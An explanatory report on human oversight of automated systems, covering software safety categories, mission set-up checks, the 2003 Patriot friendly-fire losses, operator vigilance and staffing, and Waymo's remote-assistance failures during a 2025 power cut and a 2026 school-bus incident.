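NUREG-0711, the NRC's manual for reviewing a plant's whole human factors programme, covers more than timing. It lists the treatment of important human actions as a separate element of the programme, alongside function allocation and task analysis. When a plant changes its control room or its risk-important human actions, the manual calls for preserving the defences against human error, for example with a second check or independent verification that someone has performed the action correctly. It warns against relying too heavily on measures such as procedures and training to make up for a weak design, and urges caution about relying on new human actions that could create shared errors.

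In the invented mission, this reasoning points to the search area. The officer has plenty of time to approve it, so a separately briefed reviewer would help more than a bigger time margin.

Before calculating a margin, designers have to decide whether a person should have the job. An American Nuclear Society standard covers this decision for reactors. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, the standard includes requirements for determining whether operators may start or adjust a nuclear safety system, or whether automatic protection or a redesign is required instead.

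### How military software categories depend on time

US military programmes address the question of time through their assessment of software. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, says that it is difficult to estimate how often a piece of software will fail, and that past failure rates are little use because most software is written for one application. The standard therefore combines the severity of a possible accident with the amount of control the software has over the hardware, which it divides into five categories.

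| Category | What the software does | What else can prevent an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls potentially dangerous hardware | No planned, safe way to detect the problem and intervene |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | Independent safeguards have time to intervene, or the operator takes a planned action |
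| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions | Several independent safeguards for each hazard |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information to an operator | The operator does not have to act on it to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety and supplies no safety information | Nothing needed |

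*Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) describes this use of control categories as unique to the standard. The line between the first two categories depends on whether anything can detect a problem and intervene before the accident, so the same code could fall on either side depending on the vehicle's speed and the quality of its link. It would be hard to argue that the software controlling the ascent belongs in category 2 if the operator has 10 seconds, and much easier if the operator has 30. Time alone does not determine the category, however, because the standard also expects the safeguard to be independent, and the ship's alarm relies on the vehicle to announce its ascent and report its position correctly. If the vehicle's software gets the position wrong, the operator may see no reason to intervene, even with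 enough time to do so.

The category affects how much checking the software gets. If an accident could kill someone, the standard requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing, for both category 1 and category 2. For an accident one step less severe, such as a permanent partial disability or a loss of between $1 million and $10 million, category 2 software does not need the code analysis. A programme can therefore save money by claiming that somebody could intervene in time, so reviewers have good reason to ask for measured times before accepting the claim.

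One note in the standard confusingly assumes that, for displays that call for immediate action, the time available "does not exceed" the time required. Taken literally, this means the operator has just enough time or too little. A programme that relies on the operator should instead state in its own safety plan that the time required must not exceed the time available.

The standard also ranks ways to reduce risk. Eliminating the hazard comes first, followed by changing the design, adding engineered safety features, adding warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Programmes should avoid relying on the last group alone where an accident could be critical or catastrophic. An alarm that prompts an operator to halt the ascent is a warning device backed by training. Changing the ascent, or fitting a sensor that makes the vehicle wait when it detects engine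 noise, ranks higher.

Anyone using the categories on a contract should check which text applies. The catalogue entry for the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a September 2023 amendment as the current version. A 2024 briefing on the National Defense Industrial Association's website describes a working group that was to recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it, or replace parts of it with non-government standards.

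### Designs that need few operator actions

A design can also pass the time test by not needing the operator to act. The NRC provides for such designs in Part 53, its new licensing rule for advanced reactors. According to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), the commission finalised the rule in March 2026. As Morrow and Hughes Green explain, the rule separates "self-reliant" reactors, which can deal with accidents by themselves, from those that depend on operator interaction. This classification is key to how much human factors work the developer must do.

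The rule keeps operators at self-reliant reactors. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that some facilities, mainly those that do not rely on people for core safety functions, may use operators who work under a general licence, with less need for site-specific licensing. The design must still reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles wherever the developer expects people to perform or support safety or emergency functions. The NRC is also developing a companion rule, Part 57, for microreactors and other designs whose accidents would have minor consequences.

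Morrow and Hughes Green contrast a plant where the operator has only a basic manual shutdown with a harder case, a highly autonomous plant whose operators may still have to intervene in conditions that nobody anticipated. A designer can fill in the table for a shutdown button, because it has a definite effect and testers can measure how long people take to press it. "Intervene if something unexpected happens" is leftover allocation again, and testers cannot measure the time it requires because the task has not been described.

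The mine-hunting programme could apply the idea of self-reliance by checking whether it could accept the result of inaction in every row. It could accept a closed channel, a vehicle on deck, an extra possible mine or a repeated search, and perhaps even the loss of the vehicle. It could not accept a collision with a boat, so the vehicle would need its own way to stop an ascent. Self-reliance protects against a missing input but not a wrong one, so the officer could still approve the wrong search area or accept a bad result.

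## Mission set-up and authorisation

Even a vehicle that is fully autonomous at sea needs set-up, because nobody can delegate a task without specifying it. Designers can only move this touchpoint. If a planning program writes the mine hunter's mission, a person still has to set up the program, and a mistake there affects every vehicle it plans for.

Authorisation is a separate input from set-up, in which someone with the authority to do so allows the vehicle to act on the settings the operator has entered. The approval should cover one exact version of the plan, and any later change should cancel it. Otherwise the crew could launch a different plan from the one an officer approved.

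The table shows what set-up fixes for the invented mine-hunting mission, and how each setting could be wrong without looking wrong.

| Setting | Correct entry | Wrong entry that looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find mines and record their positions | Map the seabed, which produces no list of mines |
| Area | The ordered channel, 6 km by 1 km | The next channel along |
| Time limit | Back at the ship by 18:00 local time | 18:00 in another time zone |
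| Operating mode | Operator labels unclear contacts | Vehicle labels every contact itself |
| Object classes | Moored mines and seabed mines | Moored mines only |
| Permitted actions | May leave the channel by 200 m to avoid a boat | May leave it by 2,000 m |
| Behaviour when the link is lost | Continue to the next surfacing point | Return to the launch point, which the ship has left |

The vehicle's software would accept every entry in the last column. Some are wrong only in combination. For example, returning to the launch point is sensible if the ship is still there. The operator may not have typed the wrong value at all, because many settings start with a default. An engineer chose those defaults without knowing the mission, and an officer who approves the plan approves them too.

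### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's automated Patriot air and missile defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Settings that people other than the operators had chosen in advance contributed to this failure.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) worked on Army air defence as an engineering psychologist for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. Crews used the mode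 against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot system misidentified an RAF Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading towards the Patriot crew. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired in self-defence.

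Other people had already made most of the important decisions. The classification criteria in Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

A second safeguard, identification friend or foe (IFF), failed. IFF equipment sends a coded signal to an aircraft, which replies with a code. The Tornado did not reply in the encrypted mode, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, but the missile battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to get and left its crew with a poor picture of the airspace.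 The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although loading them might not have saved this Tornado if the power failure had disabled all its IFF modes.

The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats, with little attention to false alarms or Iraq's own weapons. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew's last input failed even though they did what they were supposed to do. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found that the crew had followed the procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent.

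The settings were also a poor match for the traffic. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Including the two friendly aircraft, 2 of 11 engagements were against friends, although only about one sortie in 20,000 was engaged this way. A largely automatic protocol suits a heavy missile attack, but when friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, misclassifying even a tiny fraction of them can make a large share of apparent threats false. Planners could have foreseen that ratio before the war, but a crew looking at one radar symbol could not work it out in a minute.

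### A safeguard that changed what a command meant

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired again. Hawley recounts that they had units put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. The system could still select a target, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes the interceptor found no missile at the predicted location and that its own seeker then picked up the F/A-18.

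The new safeguard had turned a preparatory command into a command to fire, but the command kept its old name. The second look could work only if the director knew that the batteries were in automatic mode, and he either did not know or forgot under pressure.

The official findings held the soldiers more responsible. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a military investigation attributed the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not explain how. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight and argues that the crews acted as the Army had trained them to.

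Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he is not a neutral witness. Still, his account explains how an order to prepare could launch a missile, and it could be correct even if somebody also broke a rule. Ding (2024) argues that earlier choices by procurement officials and contractors about software development were central to the accident risk, without denying that people made errors.

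### When a person has no time to judge

The Department of Defense now uses missile defence as an example of human review that may not work as intended. A person with only a short time to respond may be unable to act effectively, or may blindly trust or distrust the system, so including a person in the decision may not guarantee human judgment. The department cites Hawley for this, so its guidance does not independently confirm his view.

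More time alone would not be enough. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the system's classification, no IFF reply and a limited view of the surrounding airspace, so they had little basis for rejecting the classification. If an operator approves whatever appears on the screen, the approval adds a delay and a person to hold responsible but does not change the error rate. Before the battery went on duty, by contrast, officers could have asked which missiles Iraq had, how many friendly aircraft would fly nearby and whether the IFF codes had arrived.

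In 2003, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units' operations, first responded by barring them from firing without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says that this effectively took Patriot out of action, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to request permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the arrangement went untested during the war. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

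The Army also added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills needed for situation awareness had atrophied because 12 years of training had focused mainly on ballistic missiles. Despite these changes, Hawley found that training was not much longer and that soldiers still moved on before they were fully proficient. Similar incidents kept occurring in operational tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

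The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. The head of RAF Strike Command proposed a cheaper measure, an IFF challenge and reply between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off. This would reveal a failed transponder before the aircraft came within range of a friendly missile battery.

### Checking the plan before launch

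Designers can build several checks into set-up. The simplest is a range check, in which software rejects values outside fixed limits. Suppose the mine hunter's operator enters the latitude of one corner of the search area, and the software draws the whole area from it but rejects any corner more than 10 km from the ship. Typing 21.6 minutes of latitude instead of 12.6 would move the area almost 17 km, and the software would block it. Typing 12.9 would move the area about 560 metres, and the software would accept it. If the channel runs east to west and is 1 km wide, more than half of it would go unsearched.

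Tighter limits catch more errors but also reject more good plans. If 5% of plans are wrong, and a strict check flags 90% of those and 20% of the correct ones, 1,000 plans will produce 45 true warnings and 190 false ones. Operators who find that four in five warnings are false may start overriding them all. A range check would not have helped the Patriot battery much, because the worldwide missile criteria were valid settings, although they did not suit the war being fought.

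A simulated preview shows the consequences of a plan, including those caused by several settings acting together. A Patriot simulation with a false track and a launcher then returned to ready would have shown the launcher firing a missile. The mine hunter's crew could see where the vehicle would go if it lost its link at the worst moment. The programme has to update the simulator whenever the vehicle's software changes, and the crew has to spend time watching the preview. If the preview compresses ten hours into one minute, a two-minute detour into a shipping lane lasts a fifth of a second, so the software should also list such events. A preview can be wrong in the same way as the vehicle, for example if both use the same bad forecast of the current.

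In a plain-language read-back, software turns the settings into sentences about what the system will do. For the Patriot batteries, the most useful sentence would have been "If you bring a launcher to ready, it will fire at this track without further approval." The software must generate the sentences from the settings loaded on the vehicle, because a read-back of what the operator typed would not reveal a failed upload. Engineers have to write and test the wording for every setting, and a wrong sentence could hide a dangerous value. People also skim text they have seen many times. Listing the changes since the last mission first would help, but it would draw attention away from any error already in that mission.

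Confirmation by a second person requires another trained person at launch. It does little good if both people share the same mistake, for example if headquarters has changed the channel and both are working from yesterday's order. It would be better for the officer to get the latest order directly from headquarters and enter the area without seeing the operator's version, so that software can compare the two. This would catch both the outdated order and the 560-metre slip, but not a mistake by headquarters.

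An approval that expires protects against a plan that has become wrong since the officer approved it. The mine hunter's approval could last two hours, with the officer renewing it each time the vehicle surfaces. A ten-hour mission would then need four renewals. If each radio contact independently has a 5% chance of failing, about 19% of missions would lose their authority before finishing. If each approval lasted slightly over four hours and the vehicle still surfaced every two, it could miss one contact and continue, and fewer than 1% of missions would be cut short. But the vehicle could then follow an outdated plan for twice as long. The crew must also know what the vehicle does when its authority runs out, since stopping in a shipping lane may be more dangerous than carrying on. If renewals are frequent, the officer can also start pressing "approve" out of habit, without looking at what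 has changed.

For the mine hunter, the officer's separate entry should take priority, because searching the wrong water is the set-up error most likely to result in losing a ship. A range check takes little work to add, so it should be included too. The preview and read-back matter most when the vehicle has many modes or when crews often change how they use it, as the Patriot units did.

### What US weapons policy requires

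The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy that defines autonomous weapon systems, requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department must also establish training, doctrine and procedures for each system. A weapon should complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it should stop or ask for more input. The limits on time and area are therefore safety settings as well as planning details. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also lists a requirement that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

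The testing rules, which the Department of Defense reproduces in its guidebook, call for realistic developmental and operational tests, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Any change made after the first operational tests must be tested to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers must identify new operating states, and the department's director of operational testing can order extra tests of each one. Senior officials review each weapon covered by the review process before formal development and again before fielding. The department recommends applying the same principles to autonomous systems that are not weapons.

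Patriot's automatic mode with the launchers on standby was in effect a new operating state, which commanders created during a war by changing a procedure, without changing any software. The retesting rules mainly concern changes to the weapon, although they also require monitoring for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing. A programme would be safer if it treated any new crew procedure that changes what a command does as a new operating state, and tried it in a simulator first.

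The 2023 edition was still the latest in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Breaking Defense reported that it added clarifications, a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. In June 2026 the president ordered an update by 3 September, which Just Security described as still pending in late July. Contract writers should therefore confirm which edition is in force and whether it keeps these requirements.

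The update worries some in Congress. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked how the secretary would mitigate those risks if the revision compressed testing or limited the use of human judgment. His questions, listed in a U.S. Senate press release, also include how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from firing on US troops.

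Military doctrine is also moving people away from individual decisions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance approved in April 2026 that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If people move from starting actions to monitoring them, they will have to exercise more of their judgment when they choose the settings.

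### Seeding errors into mission plans

A programme can test its set-up process by deliberately putting errors into mission plans and counting how many crews catch them before launch. Crews should have their usual preparation time, displays and interruptions. They may know that the programme sometimes seeds errors, but not which plans contain them. Most plans should be correct, so that crews don't expect an error every time and the programme can measure how often they reject a good plan.

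The seeded errors should include some that no single screen reveals, such as an outdated order that reaches both the operator and the officer. Testers need to record every altered plan and block its launch, because an error they forget to remove could affect a real mission.

The results below are invented. Each of 24 crews receives all five errors, mixed in with correct plans over several weeks. The officer reviews the plan on the operator's screen and does not enter the area separately.

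| Seeded error | Software caught it | Operator caught it | Officer caught it | Nobody caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area moved by 17 km | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area moved by 560 m | 0 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Vehicle labels all contacts itself | 0 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Lost-link rule left over from the last mission | 0 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Operator and officer both have an outdated order | 0 | 1 | 2 | 21 |

Overall, the process catches 77 of 120 errors, or 64%. This figure means little because it depends on the mix of errors the testers chose. Without the easy 17 km error, the catch rate falls to 55%, and adding more errors of that kind would raise the rate without making any mission safer. The programme should report each error type separately and set a pass mark for each based on the harm that type could do.

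The crews caught the 560-metre error 17 times out of 24, but this 71% rate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 87%. The outdated-order test doesn't need a more precise estimate, since 21 of the 24 crews would have launched. More training in reading coordinates would not help them, because their coordinates matched the order they were given. The programme should send the officer the current order separately, have the officer enter the area without seeing the operator's plan, and repeat the test with a different outdated order, since the crews will have talked about the first one.

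## Supervising several systems and answering their requests

During a mission, operators may either watch the systems for trouble or answer the systems' questions one at a time. An operator who is watching can catch a problem that the system has missed, but only while paying attention. Answering questions removes the need to search for trouble, but a vehicle sends no question about a mistake it has not detected. A programme that replaces watching with answering therefore relies on the vehicle to detect its own mistakes, and the function allocation should state this.

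### Watching for trouble

Research on watching goes back to the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines on long patrols. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small, regular steps. Twelve times each half hour it made a double step, and they had to press a key when they saw it. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour of a two-hour session. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the decline. Since most of the loss comes early, cutting a shift from eight hours to four would do little to help a watcher who gets no breaks.

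Rare problems are also harder to see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a tool, much as baggage screeners search for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A more reliable vehicle has fewer problems, so its supervisor may be more likely to miss each one. Supervisors know far more about their systems than these volunteers knew about dials and pictures, so the percentages won't carry over to a control room, but the direction of the effect probably will.

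Watching is hard even when there is little to do. A 2008 review by Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews concluded that sustained watching is stressful and takes hard mental work. In a 2013 experiment, the engineer Missy Cummings and colleagues had people supervise simulated uncrewed vehicles for four hours, with input needed only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The participants were distracted almost half the time. The second-best performer was distracted for nearly a third of the session but did well by returning to the task at intervals. It may therefore be more realistic to expect regular checks than constant attention, provided problems leave enough time to respond. Someone who checks every five minutes will find a new problem an average of two and a half minutes after it starts.

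A heavy workload also makes operators miss failures. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people track a target and manage fuel in a flight simulation while automation monitored the engine gauges. People caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. The other tasks drew their attention away from the automation, particularly when they had no reason to worry about it.

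Adding vehicles doesn't reliably relieve a supervisor's boredom, because problems arise irregularly. The extra vehicles leave some quiet periods as they were and make the busy periods busier.

### How many systems one person can handle

Robotics researchers, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, developed a simple estimate in the early 2000s. Neglect time is how long a system can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it. The number of systems that one person can handle, called the fan-out, is

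fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a robot can run alone for 10 minutes and each interaction takes 2 minutes, the operator can serve five other robots before the first needs attention again. Counting the first, the fan-out is six.

The formula assumes that all the systems are alike, that both times are constant and that the systems need attention one after another at perfect intervals. It also assumes that the operator switches between them instantly and never rests. At the calculated limit, the operator is busy every second. If two robots need help at once, one must wait, and the operator has no spare time to catch up.

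Cummings and Paul Mitchell added three kinds of waiting to the estimate in 2008. A vehicle may wait in a queue, wait while the operator works out what is going on, or wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. In their simulation of drones, waiting lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators had not noticed that drones needed help. Predicted capacity still fell by 36% when the drones were so automated that the operator handled only exceptions. The simulated drones were independent of one another, so even the reduced figures do not allow for an event that affects all of them.

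When a vehicle sends a request, it removes most of the delay in noticing that it needs attention. The request may still wait in a queue, and the operator still needs time to understand the scene. That can take longer if requests go to whoever is free, because that person may never have seen the vehicle before.

### When everybody asks at once

Suppose a company has 200 vehicles, each vehicle sends one request every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The 100 requests that arrive each hour then take 50 minutes to answer, or 0.83 of one person's time. The fan-out formula gives a limit of 240 vehicles per person, since each vehicle runs alone for 119.5 minutes between requests. One person therefore seems to be enough.

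The table shows what happens if the questions arrive independently at random times and the answers vary in length around an average of 30 seconds.

| People on duty | Share of time they are busy | Average wait before someone starts on a question | Questions that wait more than 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | 150 seconds | 71% |
| Two | 42% | 6 seconds | 8% |

Two people are enough, although each is idle more than half the time. This idle time keeps waits short, so a manager who cuts it to save money will lengthen the queue.

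If a shared event, such as a power cut, made every vehicle send a request every five minutes, the fleet would generate 2,400 requests an hour. Two people can answer 240, so keeping up would take 20 people working without a pause. Two people would reach their limit when each vehicle sent one request every 50 minutes, only 2.4 times the normal rate.

The backlog eventually levels off because a vehicle that stops to wait sends no new questions. If every vehicle waits where it is, half of the fleet has stopped in under four minutes, and about 160 vehicles have stopped after ten. The fleet then settles at about 182 vehicles stopped and 18 moving, with each vehicle waiting about 45 minutes for a 30-second answer. When the event ends, the two people still need about an hour to clear the queue.

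A calculation based on the normal rate would miss this because it treats the questions as independent. The same event can also make each question harder, so operators take longer to answer just as more requests arrive.

### The San Francisco power cut

Something similar happened to Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled its traffic lights. Waymo uses remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers a vehicle's question or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps control. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came at once that a backlog built up, and the late answers added to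 congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

Waymo paused its service in the area, told vehicles to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It did not publish the number of requests or the length of the delays. Lost connections may also have been a problem, because Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks too. Extra staff can shorten a queue of requests but cannot help a vehicle without a connection. The public accounts do not show how many vehicles stopped for each reason.

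Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The queue example supports his emphasis on operations. Even if each vehicle follows a sensible rule of requesting help when uncertain, the fleet can still block a city if nobody has planned for all the vehicles needing help at once.

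Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. It is now giving vehicles information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the signals are out. This should shorten the queue, and it reduces safety only slightly at junctions where staff nearly always confirmed the vehicle's plan. But police were directing traffic at some junctions that day, and treating a junction as a four-way stop is wrong when an officer is waving cars through. A better update would keep the confirmation request at junctions with an officer and drop it at the others.

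### A wrong answer about a school bus

A prompt answer can also be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, encountered a school bus that was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the vehicle was the first to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

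In this case the vehicle had stopped correctly, and the human answer set it moving. The local school district has reported other Waymo vehicles passing its buses. In December, Waymo had notified regulators of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The preliminary findings describe a remote answer only in the 12 January incident, so they do not show that remote staff caused the pattern. Talk1370 (2026), an Austin radio station, reports that the NTSB has added a 25 March incident to its investigation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

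The agent's reason for answering "No" is still unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), a report on seven companies, raises the possibility that the agent had no US driving licence or that a slow connection delivered outdated information. Neither seems the most likely explanation. Waymo's staff without US licences work in the Philippines, whereas this agent was in Michigan. The typical delay to Waymo's US centres is 150 milliseconds each way, and the stop arms were still out when the vehicle moved off. A poor view of the bus, a hurried reading or a misunderstood question could each account for the error.

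More persuasively, the senator's office points out that all seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance, but this vehicle did not. If a suggested path would hit a cyclist, a vehicle can refuse it because its sensors detect the cyclist. Rejecting a wrong answer is much harder when the vehicle requested help because its own sensor data was inconclusive.

### Staffing and the 2026 rules

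Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent, but it is not a true working ratio, because some of the vehicles may be parked and the 70 include specialists who deal with collisions and the emergency services. In its reply to the senator, Waymo withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential.

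A ratio is also hard to interpret without the rate of requests, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that none of the seven companies would disclose how often staff help. Waymo says that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies, and that agents take seconds to answer on average. Both statements could be true of a normal week without showing what happens during a power cut, when vehicles may be less able to resolve requests themselves.

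With the invented rates from the queue example, an agent with 43 vehicles would be busy 18% of the time in a normal hour, but in the surge would receive 4.3 times as many requests as they could answer. Sharing staff between cities helps. If the event struck only a third of a 3,000-vehicle fleet, those vehicles would send 12,000 requests an hour to 70 agents who could answer 8,400. The agents would still fall behind, but far more slowly. Waymo matches each request to an agent certified for that type, so fewer than 70 might be able to help.

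Some jobs also last much longer than 30 seconds. The NTSB recorded that after a Waymo vehicle struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the vehicle to the curb. If one of the two people answering requests in the queue example makes a call like that, the other has to handle the queue alone, and waits climb towards 150 seconds.

In their replies, other companies describe different ways of organising the work. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and, in a surge, will reduce the number of available robotaxis, call in more people or transfer work to another centre. Reducing the number of robotaxis is the most useful of these measures because it cuts demand. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, assigns 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility gives its staff a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Research on watching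 systems does not establish which of these patterns is better, because the staff's job is to answer requests, but a programme could compare error rates early and late in a shift.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that no federal standards govern these operations and says that the senator is preparing legislation. It gives much attention to network delays, which range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds on average. Such delays matter greatly when someone is steering a car remotely, but a wait of several minutes in the queue matters far more when an operator is answering a request from a stopped vehicle. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings said that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote operations.

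California adopted rules on 28 April that set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote staff (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When emergency officials close an area, companies must direct their vehicles to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, lists the emergency provisions as in force from 1 July 2026.

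The regulations in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* distinguish a remote assistant, who gives information or advice, from a remote driver, who performs some or all of the driving in real time. One job can include both roles. Tesla's remote staff normally advise, but as a last resort they can drive a vehicle at up to 10 mph. The regulations require a company to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, before testing or deploying driverless vehicles. It must cover what triggers a request, how long responses take, what data the assistant receives, and the average and maximum network delays.

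Heavy Duty Trucking reported that an earlier draft of the rules on staff numbers would have made manufacturers assess a maximum number of vehicles and describe it to the department. Anyone planning staffing around that provision should check the adopted text. The SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, supported individual permits for remote staff but doubted that the proposed rules on remote driving were adequate. Permits show that staff have met a standard but do not ensure that enough of them are on duty.

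### Designing the request

The wording of a request affects the errors people make. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean that it is not a school bus or that its signals are off. Asking the questions separately would show which the agent meant, and an autonomous vehicle that had identified a school bus with high confidence could flag a contradictory answer. The agent also needs a "cannot tell" button and a view of the last several seconds as well as the present, because a flashing light may be dark in any one frame.

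When Motional's vehicles request help, they send a proposed plan that the agent can approve or change. This saves time, which helps when many requests arrive at once, but it also encourages agents to approve the plan they are shown. For a question of fact, the agent could answer before seeing the software's conclusion.

The vehicle can then combine the answer with its own evidence. If its cameras indicate a 90% chance that the bus signals are on, and staff answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time, the chance that the signals are on is still 16% after a "No". The vehicle should therefore stay where it is and send the question to somebody else. A second "No" lowers the chance to 0.4%, if the two people's errors are independent. A "Yes" does not need a second answer, because a mistaken "Yes" only delays the vehicle.

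Where a vehicle waits for an answer can matter as much as how long it waits. A vehicle that sends its question from the stop line blocks the lane until the answer comes. In the two-person example, an ordinary question takes about 36 seconds, including the wait, and a car at 25 mph covers 400 metres in that time. The car could send its question 400 metres before the junction if other vehicles had already reported the dark signal. If no answer arrives, it needs a fallback that suits its location, such as pulling over before the junction.

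Answering requests in the order they arrive is a poor rule. Photographs from San Francisco showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to free particular vehicles before others can move. This is difficult if the software treats every vehicle as independent. Freeing a vehicle that has four others stuck behind it does more good than answering requests from those four. Vehicles blocking an ambulance or standing on a railway crossing should come first.

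Somebody has to be free to answer calls from first responders. If these calls joined the ordinary queue in the two-person example, 8% would miss California's 30-second limit in a normal hour, and nearly all would miss it in the surge. Even if they went to the head of the queue, about one in seven would wait too long in the surge, because both people would already be answering other questions.

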